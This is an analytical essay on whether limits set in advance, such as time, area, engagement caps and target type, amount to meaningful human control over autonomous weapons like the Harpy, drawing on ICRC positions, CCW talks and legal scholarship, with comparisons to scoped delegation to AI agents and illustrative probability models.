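# Do limits set in advance amount to meaningful human control? Autonomous weapons and AI agents compared

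## Limits set in advance, human control and oversight: the terms of the question

Pre-authorized bounds are limits that a person sets before a machine starts acting, so that the machine can act within them without further approval. They may restrict how long it runs, the area it covers, the kinds of things it may act on, or how much it may do in total. Armed forces set such limits on some weapons. Businesses and individuals set them on AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task by operating other software. People disagree about whether someone who has only set the limits still controls what happens within them, and for weapons this disagreement has continued through more than a decade of treaty talks.

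A loitering munition is a weapon that circles over an area while it searches for a target, then dives onto it. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began work on one of the earliest, the Harpy, in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. According to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), users define a loitering area and specify certain radio frequencies before launch. The Harpy flies to the area by itself and searches for those frequencies. When it finds a match, it homes in on the transmitter and destroys it, with no operator immediately supervising. If the radar shuts down during the attack, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling. Its nine-hour endurance limits how long it can search, and the catalogue mentions no timer that a crew could set for a shorter period. Watts and Bode worked from public sources and call their entries indicative, since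 they have not seen the weapons tested and do not know which features armies use. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), advertises a "fully autonomous" weapon of the "fire and forget" kind.

A crew that launches a Harpy decides to destroy radars of a certain type in a certain area during the hours after launch. It does not decide which radar will be hit, where, or at what minute, and it may never learn who was standing nearby.

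Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to arrange travel to a conference. She caps its spending at $4,000, lets it use a flight search, a hotel booking site and the company calendar, and gives it a login that expires on Friday evening. The agent then makes bookings without checking with her. In the terminology of AI agents, the manager is the approver of a scoped delegation, meaning authority for named actions, resources, sums or periods. She chose the spending cap, the tools and the deadline, but not the particular non-refundable ticket with a long stopover that the agent buys at two in the morning.

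### Autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organization in Geneva whose mandate includes promoting and strengthening international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Many states share this understanding. Treaty documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

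In this definition, activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and strike a target. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, a generalized pattern such as the shape of a type of military vehicle, its heat or radar signature, or its speed and direction. The Harpy's profile is a set of radio frequencies. An engagement is each application of force to a target the weapon has selected.

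The definition covers much old technology, including mines and some of the gun systems that shoot down incoming missiles. An AWS need not contain any AI. The definition excludes a drone that only navigates by itself, or that locks onto a target a person has already picked. The important feature of an AWS is that its user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly where and when the strike will come.

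That ignorance is awkward because the main IHL rules on attacks depend on facts about particular targets at particular times.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Some things are military objectives by nature, such as a radar, a tank or a warship. Others become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, and can quickly lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way, but it looks the same to a sensor after that use ends.

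Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage vary with place and time. Destroying one radar may bring little advantage on its own but a great deal if it helps to disable an air-defence system. The ICRC accepts that a commander who sends loitering weapons against radars as part of an attack on such a system may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. The expected civilian harm, however, depends on who and what will be near each radar at the moment of impact.

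Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate. In the ICRC's view, if an AWS strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, the rule may oblige a unit to use another weapon that leaves a person time to prevent civilian harm, where doing so is feasible.

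These duties fall on people. In an earlier statement, *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, the ICRC told government experts that humans apply the law and machines do not, and that any weapon should be judged by the degree of human control over it, however simple or sophisticated the technology.

### The talks in Geneva

The experts it was addressing work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. In 2013 its member states agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Discussions began in 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts open to all member states has led them since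 2017, according to Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The Group can draft texts and make recommendations, but they are not binding.

In 2019 the Group affirmed that human judgement is essential to the lawful use of autonomous weapons by states. By late 2026 it had reached consensus on the elements of a possible international instrument, which include the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but had left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Anews reported that a Review Conference in November 2026 then gave the Group two more years, through 2028, to develop the instrument and recommend a legal form.

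The CCW decides by consensus, so a single determined country can block what most others want. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an instrument. A month later, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the CCW conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and the ICRC, which wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest, said it regretted the outcome. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, a Human Rights Watch official had already accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress. The rule also affects how to read the Group's texts,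 because governments often understand the wording they have all accepted in different ways.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" dominates the debate and is older than the Group. A 2014 paper by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, credits it to Article 36, a small British organization that works to prevent harm from weapons.

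Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) criticised British policy. A defence minister had assured Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. But two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note describing an unmanned aircraft that patrols an area, looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that having the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensor readings would be only a small technical step further, and would be "entirely legal" provided that the controlling system could be shown to have assessed the principles of IHL properly.

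Article 36 concluded that a promise of "human control" without further detail excluded very little. It pointed out that a human sets at least some parameters for any weapon people imagine, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control." It asked for *meaningful* control over *individual attacks* and listed some minimum requirements. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, why a specific object has been suggested as a target, and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

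The objection to limits set in advance is as old as the phrase "meaningful human control", but it is narrower than it may look. Article 36 acknowledged that ship-mounted anti-missile guns and certain sensor-fuzed munitions already strike on sensor readings, and that the case for their lawfulness rests on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling how long and where it functions. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to define these parameters so that together they would ensure meaningful control. That seems to leave room for limits that ensure such control, if they are tight enough and well enough understood. Article 36 also allowed that one attack may include several target objects, but it objected to a weapon that carries out multiple attacks, each of which would require its own timely look at the target and its surroundings.

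The phrase spread quickly and lost precision. By 2014 UNIDIR had noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some now meant control over the weapon system, while others meant control over its critical functions, chiefly selecting and attacking targets. The difference is large for a Harpy. Its crew may control the weapon, in that they know what it does and decide when to release it, without controlling the attack on any one radar. UNIDIR also cited Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, who objected that many uncontroversial existing weapons would fail one set of minimum standards for meaningful control proposed to the CCW in May 2014.

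### Approving, supervising and setting limits

People disagree partly because they mean different things by "control". UNIDIR found that some take it to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision, including whether to attack a given target. Others thought that good design and reliable, predictable behaviour could provide enough control without a person taking part in each decision.

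The most demanding arrangement requires a person to approve each act. The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, has a camera as well as a radio seeker, and Watts and Bode describe a mode in which the operator inspects the target on video and must authorize the strike. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes IAI's claim that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can stop an attack at any stage. The office manager would do the same if she confirmed every booking.

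Supervision means watching a system while it acts and being able to intervene or stop it in time. Defensive guns, such as those that protect ships, can select and fire at targets by themselves while an operator stands by to cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have such a supervisor, though armies have used mines with far looser controls.

When limits are set in advance, the person does all of their work before the system is activated. The Harpy, as Watts and Bode describe it, nearly fits this description.

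One difference between these arrangements is what happens when the person does nothing. If the manager has to approve each booking and goes out to lunch, the agent books nothing. If she is supervising, the booking goes through while she is out, although she could have stopped it. If she has set limits in advance and cannot watch or intervene, it makes no difference whether she is there.

In practice, a system can combine limits set in advance with human supervision. The Mini Harpy flies to a loitering area that its users programmed before launch, and the operator takes over for the search. An AI agent may be free to spend up to $200 but need approval above that. For AI agents, the usual term is "oversight", meaning a person's ability to understand, monitor, correct and stop what the agent does. This definition fits supervision better than a budget, so it is not obvious that someone who delegates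 a task within set limits and then stops monitoring it is still overseeing the agent.

### Three questions that "control" runs together

A person might also want control in order to limit the effects of an act, to ensure that someone judges that particular act, or to make someone answerable for it. An arrangement can achieve one of these without the others.

If the Harpy works as described, its effects are limited to destroying a transmitter on one of the listed frequencies, in or around the loitering area, within nine hours. But nobody has judged the particular radar it hits or looked at what stands beside it. An operator who studies a target on a screen before approving the strike has judged that particular strike, but its effects were not limited enough if the warhead also wrecks the building next door.

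A person can be answerable for an outcome without having had control or oversight of it. An army can hold the commander who ordered the launch responsible for every strike that follows, and the ICRC insists that commanders remain accountable for determining that their attacks are lawful. This does not show that the commander ever considered the radar in question. Similarly, a company can hold the manager responsible for the non-refundable ticket, even though she first heard of it when the invoice came.

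Article 36 made accountability one of its requirements for meaningful control, while the ICRC's position paper leaves the difficulties of holding users to account outside its scope. The paper concentrates on whether the user can foresee and limit a weapon's effects, and whether a human has made the legal judgements that IHL requires.

Limits on time, area and quantity bear most directly on the question about effects. Answerability can follow from rules about who signs for what. The question about judging the particular act is the hard one, because a limit set in advance deliberately leaves that act open. Someone who thinks such limits are enough for control must therefore hold either that judging a range of possible acts beforehand amounts to judging each of them, or that control never required a judgement on each act.

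## The Red Cross argument: judging every possible strike before activation

The ICRC holds a demanding version of the view that a person can judge a range of possible acts beforehand. It requires commanders to judge, before they activate an autonomous weapon, every strike the weapon might carry out. Limits on time, area and number of strikes matter because nobody could make that judgement without them. The ICRC accepts that commanders do not pick the weapon's targets, and it does not conclude that every such weapon is unlawful.

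The ICRC (2021) recommended these limits to governments in a short position statement dated 12 May 2021, with a background paper attached. It explains its legal reasoning more fully in its position paper on autonomous weapons and IHL, first issued in October 2025. A later edition, dated December 2025 and published online in March 2026, adds an executive summary and small editorial changes but does not change the wording on what counts as an attack, on possible strikes or on instructions given in advance.

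### Five premises

The ICRC does not number its premises, but the reasoning runs as follows.

1. People, not machines, have duties under IHL. Commanders and combatants must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and they cannot delegate this to a machine.
2. The user of an AWS does not choose, and probably will not know, what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.
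3. Once active, the weapon needs no further human decision before it strikes. People must therefore make their legal assessment before activation.
4. Since they do not yet know the target, they must assess every possible strike, whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon is active. They must also allow for any relevant change they can reasonably foresee.
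5. They can do this only if strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small.

An armed force can therefore use an AWS lawfully only within strict constraints.

The wording of the law supports the claim that the duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A critic could answer that the rules prescribe an analysis, and that a capable enough machine might one day complete it. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but says a person must decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. For example, a Harpy may measure a radio signal, but a person must judge that whatever emits that signal in that area is a lawful target,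 and that the receiver is reliable enough to find it.

By definition, the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target it will strike, so this point is hard to dispute. In 2021 the ICRC drew a stronger conclusion from it. It held that people who use weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen will always find it harder to foresee and restrict the effects than people who choose their targets. The ICRC was replying to supporters of autonomous weapons, who often claim that machines will comply with international humanitarian law better than humans do. It called this the wrong comparison, because humans use the weapon in either case. It based its conclusion on the user's loss of knowledge about the target and gave no measurements. A weapon with a good sensor might still hit fewer wrong objects than a tired gunner, but the ICRC's argument does not depend on whether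 it would, because it rests only on what the user does not know.

The argument is weaker when it concludes that people must make these assessments before activation. An AWS can have a supervisor, as ships' anti-missile guns do, so people can make some assessments afterward. A less demanding conclusion still holds. The weapon will strike if the operator does nothing, so by the time of activation somebody must be satisfied that doing nothing would be lawful.

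### How one judgement can cover many strikes

Nobody can examine every possible strike individually, so a commander has to make a general judgement. That judgement is sound only if the possible strikes are alike in the legally relevant respects.

Suppose a navy activates a weapon against one type of enemy warship on the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, where the ICRC says the risks are easier to manage. The commander does not need to know which ship the weapon will strike, because any vessel that fits the target profile will almost certainly be a warship, and no civilians will be near it. If the same weapon searches a busy strait, a ferry may be passing one warship and not another, so the commander can no longer make a single judgement that covers both strikes.

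Time matters because the commander's information goes out of date. According to the 2021 background paper, limits on time, area and scale are meant to let users understand the situation well enough to anticipate an attack's effects and be "reasonably certain" at launch that it will comply with IHL. The ICRC adds that these limits also reduce the risk of circumstances changing during the attack and make supervision easier.

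The ICRC requires users to be "reasonably certain" that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. They must account for reasonably foreseeable changes and predict the weapon's effects with a reasonable degree of certainty, but they need not prove that nothing can go wrong, which would be impossible for any weapon. The ICRC does not say how likely an unlawful strike has to be before the commander must hold back, though its remarks on swarms suggest a low tolerance. Predictions about a complex swarm would have to rest on probability distributions, and the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. But any estimate of a sensor's reliability is a probability too. A commander would need to know how much uncertainty is acceptable in order to apply the test, and the position paper does not make this clear.

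On the ICRC's argument, limits are necessary for human control but not sufficient. Its 2021 recommendation called for limits on duration, geographical scope and scale "including to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". The limits make that judgement possible, but someone still has to make it. If an officer reuses yesterday's search area and time limit without asking whether refugees moved into the area overnight, the weapon operates within limits, but the officer has not judged its possible strikes.

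The ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* says that IHL requires human control over a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily direct human control over the weapon itself at every stage. Article 36 had asked for more. It wanted people to know why a specific object had been suggested as a target, whereas a commander can meet the ICRC's standard without ever learning which object that was.

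### What the bans and the other limits add

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts all others. The restrictions would cover the type of target, the duration and area of use, the number of engagements, the presence of civilians, and human supervision. Limits on time and area are only part of the proposal because some problems remain however short the time and small the area.

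If users do not know what will trigger a weapon, they cannot know what it might hit, even if it is limited to ten minutes. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. It is most concerned about machine learning software whose workings nobody can explain, or which can change after an attack has begun, and about swarms whose members interact in unexpected ways. Its 2024 draft wording would require users to be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, in particular what will cause it to apply force, and to predict and limit its effects.

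Simpler weapons can fail the same test in some conditions. Users have to know whether a sensor works differently at night or in bad weather, and how it reacts to false signals from the enemy. The ICRC would class an attack as indiscriminate if a unit activated a weapon against troop carriers where the unit could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

When a weapon targets people, even a very short time limit may be too long, because a person's legal status can change within seconds. Soldiers who are surrendering, or too badly wounded to defend themselves, are protected from attack. But a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it and fire. There is also no agreed signal of surrender that a weapon could be programmed to detect. The ICRC notes that some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and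 the United States, treat it as a request to talk. Motive can also matter. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection during the theft.

The ICRC also objects to these weapons on ethical grounds, which its later paper leaves aside. In 2021 the ICRC argued that killing people based on a target profile reduces human life to sensor data and removes the possibility of restraint, since a person may decide not to use force even when it would be lawful. If that is right, no limit on time or area would answer the objection.

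**Types of target.** Limiting an AWS to military objectives by nature reduces the risk that a target's status will change before the strike. A short time limit also reduces that risk, but it cannot help a sensor distinguish a truck carrying enemy soldiers from a truck of the same shape carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC contrasts this case with that of a weapon set to respond to the signature of a type of military submarine. A merchant ship is less likely to trigger that weapon.

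**Situations of use.** Even a small area can be crowded with civilians, and the ICRC identifies two dangers to them. A bus might match a profile meant for personnel carriers, or the weapon might correctly identify and strike a military vehicle with civilians beside it. The ICRC would therefore confine autonomous weapons to places that have no civilians or from which an armed force can legitimately exclude them, for example by fencing off a military compound.

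A fast weapon could strike many times within a short period and a small area, so the ICRC wants a separate cap on the number of engagements.

The other parts of the package all depend on what people foresaw, but supervision lets a person respond to something unforeseen, such as an aid convoy that takes a wrong turn.

The ICRC's 2021 wording was looser on some of these points. It gave military objectives by nature and the absence of civilians only as examples of limits, introducing each with "such as". In 2024 the ICRC asked states to restrict targets to military objectives by nature, but for situations of use it asked only for limits that would, among other things, avoid concentrations of civilians. The later position paper would confine AWS to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

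The Red Cross's position on supervision has become more flexible. In 2021 it wanted requirements for effective supervision and timely intervention. Since 2024 it has asked for these "to the maximum extent feasible", and it says that where they are not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralize itself. This would allow some weapons that nobody supervises, and human control over those weapons would depend more on the limits set in advance.

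The requirement to judge every possible strike supports some parts of this package better than others. It fairly directly supports banning unpredictable weapons and limiting targets to stable types. It does not fully justify barring use where civilians are present, because IHL permits some incidental civilian harm if it is not excessive. In principle, a commander could judge in advance that the harm from every possible strike would be small and proportionate. The ICRC goes further partly because of risk. It argues that even a predictable weapon used only against objects leaves its user knowing less than usual about the attack, and that stricter rules make a violation less likely. The ICRC also wants a treaty because states disagree about which limits existing law already imposes.

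### One attack or many

Many IHL rules apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition is easy to apply to a single rifle shot. For a weapon that can strike several times over several hours, it is unclear whether each strike is an attack or the whole operation is one attack, and whether an attack begins at activation or only when something triggers a strike.

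Whether autonomous weapons can be lawful at all could depend on what counts as one attack. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Kwik considers the common claim that commanders must make their legal determinations for each individual attack. He argues that this requirement rules out autonomous weapons entirely if every shot is an attack, but permits extensive autonomous activity if every activation is one. He also places other options between these extremes. According to a summary of the paper by the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, an attack could consist of all the shots at one target, bursts of fire at small groups, or all the shots at targets that share some characteristic. In the summary's example, a commander has launched 13 attacks if each shot counts separately, but 8 if all the shots at a target count as one attack.

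Kwik favours a middle course, counting engagements as one attack if they are close enough together in time and space. This grouping would determine how often a commander had to verify targets or consider cancelling the attack.

The ICRC counts a separate attack each time an AWS selects and engages a particular person or object, whether with one strike or several at once. It considers each attack to have begun when a human activated the weapon. If a weapon destroys three tanks in an afternoon, it has carried out three attacks that all started at activation. The ICRC can therefore require a judgement that covers each target without ruling out AWS, because the commander can make that judgement when activating the weapon.

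It gives two reasons. One is that people must make the legal assessments, and with an AWS they can only make them before activation. This reason is somewhat circular because it defines the start of the attack in a way that makes compliance possible. Someone who doubts that AWS users can comply would say the law should not move the starting point to suit the weapon. The ICRC itself acknowledges that views differ.

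The other reason is an analogy with mines. Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which regulates landmines, applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when it explodes. If soldiers must think about a mine's victims when they lay it, the law can also require a crew to think about a Harpy's targets when they launch it.

The mine analogy supports judging strikes before activation well, but it is weaker support for the idea that one assessment can cover everything that follows. A mine stays where soldiers put it, so they can inspect the place and fence it off, while a loitering weapon may search ground that its crew has never seen. Mine law also requires more than a judgement when the mine is laid, and most states eventually banned anti-personnel mines.

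How one counts attacks affects whether a strike is proportionate. Suppose a weapon could strike up to six armoured vehicles. Five are in empty country and the sixth is parked beside an apartment block. If the operation is a single attack, the commander can weigh the deaths in the apartment block against the military value of destroying all six vehicles. On the ICRC's reading, the strike beside the apartment block has to be proportionate on its own. If it would be disproportionate, and the commander can reasonably foresee that the weapon might carry it out, the commander may not activate the weapon with those settings. A smaller search area that leaves out the apartment block could solve the problem.

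Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and other states hold that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve one composite objective, such as those on the radars of an air-defence system. But the attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and strikes that do not serve such an objective need separate assessments even if they are launched together.

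The civilian side of the calculation has no such boundary. A commander must count all reasonably foreseeable harm, including indirect harm, however late or distant. That harm can extend beyond the time and area set for the weapon. A weapon active for ten minutes over one square kilometre could damage a pumping station and leave people across a town without water for weeks.

The principle of distinction raises a related difficulty, because an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a *specific* military objective. It is unclear whether "any radar of this type in this area" is specific enough. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2023) lists what "specific" means for preprogrammed weapons among the questions that need clarifying.

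### Verifying a target the weapon has not yet found

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, questions whether anyone can finish the legal work before activation. His *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. He divides this duty into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and singling out the actual person or object (individuation).

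An operator can do much of this before launch, but cannot single out an object that the weapon has not yet found. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object selected for engagement, so it continues until that target has been identified. Nobody can therefore completely fulfil it at activation. He presents the ICRC as suggesting the opposite.

The timing affects proportionality too. The proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so operators have to verify the target before they weigh harm against advantage. Sari concludes that they cannot assess proportionality at activation unless they have fully verified the target by then, which on his account of verification they have not. He also cites a 2021 SIPRI study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac that left open how far in advance people may make legal assessments, how long an assessment remains valid,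 and whether they must keep it up to date after activation.

This objection is serious because it accepts most of the ICRC's starting points. Sari does not treat AWS as unlawful in themselves. He points out that people already take part in selecting the target, because they choose the category and the machine then looks for an instance of it. He also examines how operators and machines share the elements of verification in two arrangements modelled on real systems. But if the duty to verify still applies when the weapon finds its target, and no operator is involved at that point, only the machine can complete it. That is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's view that people cannot delegate their legal determinations.

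The ICRC could reply that matching a signal to a profile is a technical task, which it already accepts machines may carry out. If the commander has correctly judged that everything in the area that fits the profile is a lawful target, finding one establishes a fact but requires no further legal judgement. This seems right for the warship on the high seas, where the disagreement is mostly about what to call the machine's part.

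The reply is weaker when the individual object might differ from the rest of its category. A tank that its crew has abandoned as a wreck still looks like a tank to a sensor, but destroying it may offer no definite military advantage, in which case it is not a military objective by the ICRC's own account. On Sari's reading, verification is still incomplete when the weapon finds the wreck. On the ICRC's, the commander should have foreseen that there might be wrecks in the area and chosen the limits accordingly. This requires a lot of foresight from the commander when wrecks are accumulating by the hour.

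Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, thinks critics of AWS demand too much when they argue that the weapons violate the principle of distinction because they cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones. He replies that these critics misunderstand the principle, which forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. His objection has more force against critics who expect the weapon itself to make the distinction than against the ICRC, which places the duty on the user. A user could fulfill that duty by sending a weapon that cannot recognize civilians to a place where there are none.

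### Why instructions given in advance are not enough

The ICRC qualifies its own argument, concluding that instructions issued before an attack "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions". Under the rule of precautions, commanders must base their decisions on timely information, which they have to collect up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, while it is under way. The ICRC also points to the continuing duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not fulfil that duty by itself.

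At first sight this contradicts the claim that people can make their assessments only before activation. If they can make them only beforehand, and that is never enough, no AWS could be lawful.

The contradiction largely disappears once necessary conditions are distinguished from sufficient ones. The five premises show that a commander must assess every possible strike in advance, and that this assessment is impossible without limits. They do not show that a commander who has set the limits and made the assessment has no further duties. The reservation is therefore consistent with the argument that limits are necessary, but it rules out using the same argument to show that they are sufficient.

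One premise needs rewording. The ICRC cannot consistently maintain both that people can make legal assessments *only* before activation and that they must keep collecting information during the attack and cancel it if it proves unlawful. It has to mean that the first assessment must be complete enough to justify activation, and that people must revise it afterwards if they can.

The ICRC's definition of an attack makes this second duty more demanding. It dates the attack from activation, so a Harpy's whole flight is part of the attack, and for up to nine hours the crew must do what is feasible to find out whether something has changed. If the attack began only when the weapon dived at its target, the crew would have hardly any time to suspend it. The early start makes it legally possible to judge strikes in advance, but it also means the crew cannot rely on that judgement alone during the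 flight.

A crew with no means of contacting the weapon cannot feasibly cancel the attack. Under the ICRC's position, this does not by itself excuse the crew, because the unit may have had to choose a weapon that a person could still stop, such as a Mini Harpy, if that was feasible. Where no such alternative was feasible, the crew may rely on what it judged before launch, but only if the weapon can destroy or neutralize itself and has a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

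## What limits on time, area and number of strikes each achieve

The ICRC proposes limits on time, area, number of engagements and type of target, and each deals with only some of the ways a crew's judgement before launch can turn out wrong. A civilian object that fits the target profile may enter the area, or a lawful target may stop being lawful. Civilians may gather beside a target that is still lawful. A weapon that can strike several times may repeat a mistake before anyone notices.

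### Time and area

The longer a weapon searches and the more freely it moves, the harder it is to predict what it will strike. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, explains that a mobile weapon covers more ground and that the ground changes while it searches. The study does not quantify this. The model below does, using illustrative figures that are not taken from any real weapon or battlefield.

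Suppose a weapon searches A square kilometres for T hours, and civilian objects matching its target profile appear there at a rate of r per square kilometre per hour. On average, rAT of them will appear during the search. If they appear independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − exp(−rAT).

Let r be 0.001, so that an area of 1,000 km² would see one such object per hour. The chance of at least one is then:

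| Area searched | Half an hour | Six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 km² | 4.9% | 45% |

The chance is close to one in two when the limits on time and area are both loose. Tightening only one of them lowers it to roughly one in 20, and tightening both lowers it to about one in 200.

The formula depends only on the product of time and area, but the two limits help a crew in different ways. A crew can inspect a small area before launch, and can draw the boundary to leave out a road or a village. A short time limit gives the area less time to change after the inspection. Existing weapons combine the two limits differently. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for the Geneva talks, includes the examples of loitering munitions that search a wide area for long periods, and encapsulated torpedoes, which lie still underwater for long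 periods and can attack by themselves. Staying in one place restricts what a torpedo can encounter, but ships continue to enter and leave its range while it waits.

The rate r matters as much as either limit. If r were 0.1, as it might be beside a busy road, the chance under the tight limits would be 39%, almost as high as under the loose limits on quiet ground. A rule that allowed every weapon ten square kilometres for half an hour would therefore be strict in some places and lax in others.

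The model also depends on three assumptions that may well be false. The first is that the area holds no matching civilian objects at activation. If such objects are already present at an average of one per 100 km², the chance that the search area contains at least one is 10% for 10 km² and 63% for 100 km², however short the time limit. The second is that the crew knows r, but they may count traffic on a quiet day and launch the weapon while a town is evacuating. The third is that arrivals are independent, but refugees often travel in convoys. For the same average rate, convoys make it less likely that any civilian vehicle arrives, but if one does, many others will be with it.

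The result is the chance that a matching civilian object appears. The chance of a wrong strike may be lower, because the weapon may fail to detect the object or may already have used its only warhead. But the model leaves out civilians whom the weapon kills by hitting a lawful target beside them.

Twelve half-hour flights over the same ground have the same total exposure as one six-hour flight, so the model gives the same risk for both. The short flights are safer only if the crew checks the area again before each launch and cancels the flight if traffic has picked up. Much of the benefit of a time limit comes from these checks.

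An area limit can fail for technical reasons too. If an enemy feeds false position signals to a weapon that navigates by satellite, the weapon may leave the permitted area while its navigation system still places it inside. The ICRC includes such spoofing among the dangers that make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

### How quickly information goes out of date

The model so far covers new objects entering the area. A time limit also matters for objects the crew already knows about, because their legal status can change.

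Suppose that requisitioned trucks, like the vehicle in the ICRC's example, stay in military use for two hours on average, and that this use is equally likely to end in any minute, however long it has lasted. Then the chance that a truck is still in military use t hours after the last confirmation is exp(−t/2), or about 78% after 30 minutes and 5% after six hours. For the crew to be 95% sure that the truck is still in military use, the weapon would have to strike within about six minutes of the confirmation.

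The strike could come at any moment in the six hours. If every moment is equally likely, the average chance that the truck is still a lawful target is 32%. But under the ICRC's test a commander must be satisfied about every possible strike, including one at the worst moment, the end of the six hours, when the truck is almost certainly carrying vegetables again.

A useful time limit would run from the last observation rather than from activation, because the information starts to age when somebody last sees the truck. If a drone photographed the soldiers climbing in and the weapon was launched an hour later, a 30-minute limit starting at activation would allow a strike 90 minutes after the photograph, when the chance has fallen to 47%.

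The exponential model suits a crew that knows only the average length of such trips, and better intelligence could change the answer considerably. If the crew knew that the truck had just set out on a two-hour drive to the front, it could be nearly certain that the army was still using the truck after 30 minutes and had stopped using it after three hours. The model also assumes that the army does not requisition the same truck again.

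### A cap on engagements

Caps work differently, because they do not make any single strike more likely to be right.

Suppose each strike by a weapon has a one in five chance of hitting a civilian object, independent of the other strikes. If the weapon is allowed five strikes and uses them all, it will hit one civilian object on average, and the chance that it hits at least one is 67%. Lowering the cap to one strike reduces the average to 0.2 and the worst case from five wrong strikes to one. The first strike still has a one in five chance of being wrong, so if a commander could not justify that risk for a single strike, a cap on later strikes does not justify it.

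Real errors are often not independent. If software mistakes a local model of bus for a troop carrier, it will probably make the same mistake with the next bus on the route. This makes a cap on strikes more useful than it appears from the simple calculation, because the cap stops the weapon from repeating the error through the rest of its ammunition and gives people time to find out what the weapon hit.

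Capping the number of engagements limits harm only roughly. One large warhead can kill more people than six small ones, and Boulanin and colleagues expect users to know both the type and the number of munitions a weapon can deliver. A unit can also get around a cap on each weapon by launching more weapons. A Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so it can engage only once, but a crew that launches ten has authorized up to ten engagements. To limit the total, the cap would have to apply to the whole operation.

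### Limits on the type of target

Restricting the type of target changes two quantities in the model. A profile that few civilian objects match lowers r, and an object that is a military objective by nature keeps that status much longer than a requisitioned truck does.

Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user activating a weapon may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching the target profile will be a military objective. They give naval vessels and incoming missiles as examples, provided the user is reasonably certain that the nature of the target will not change while the weapon operates. They reject the assumption for a bridge, which is not a military objective by nature, unless somebody controls the surroundings in real time.

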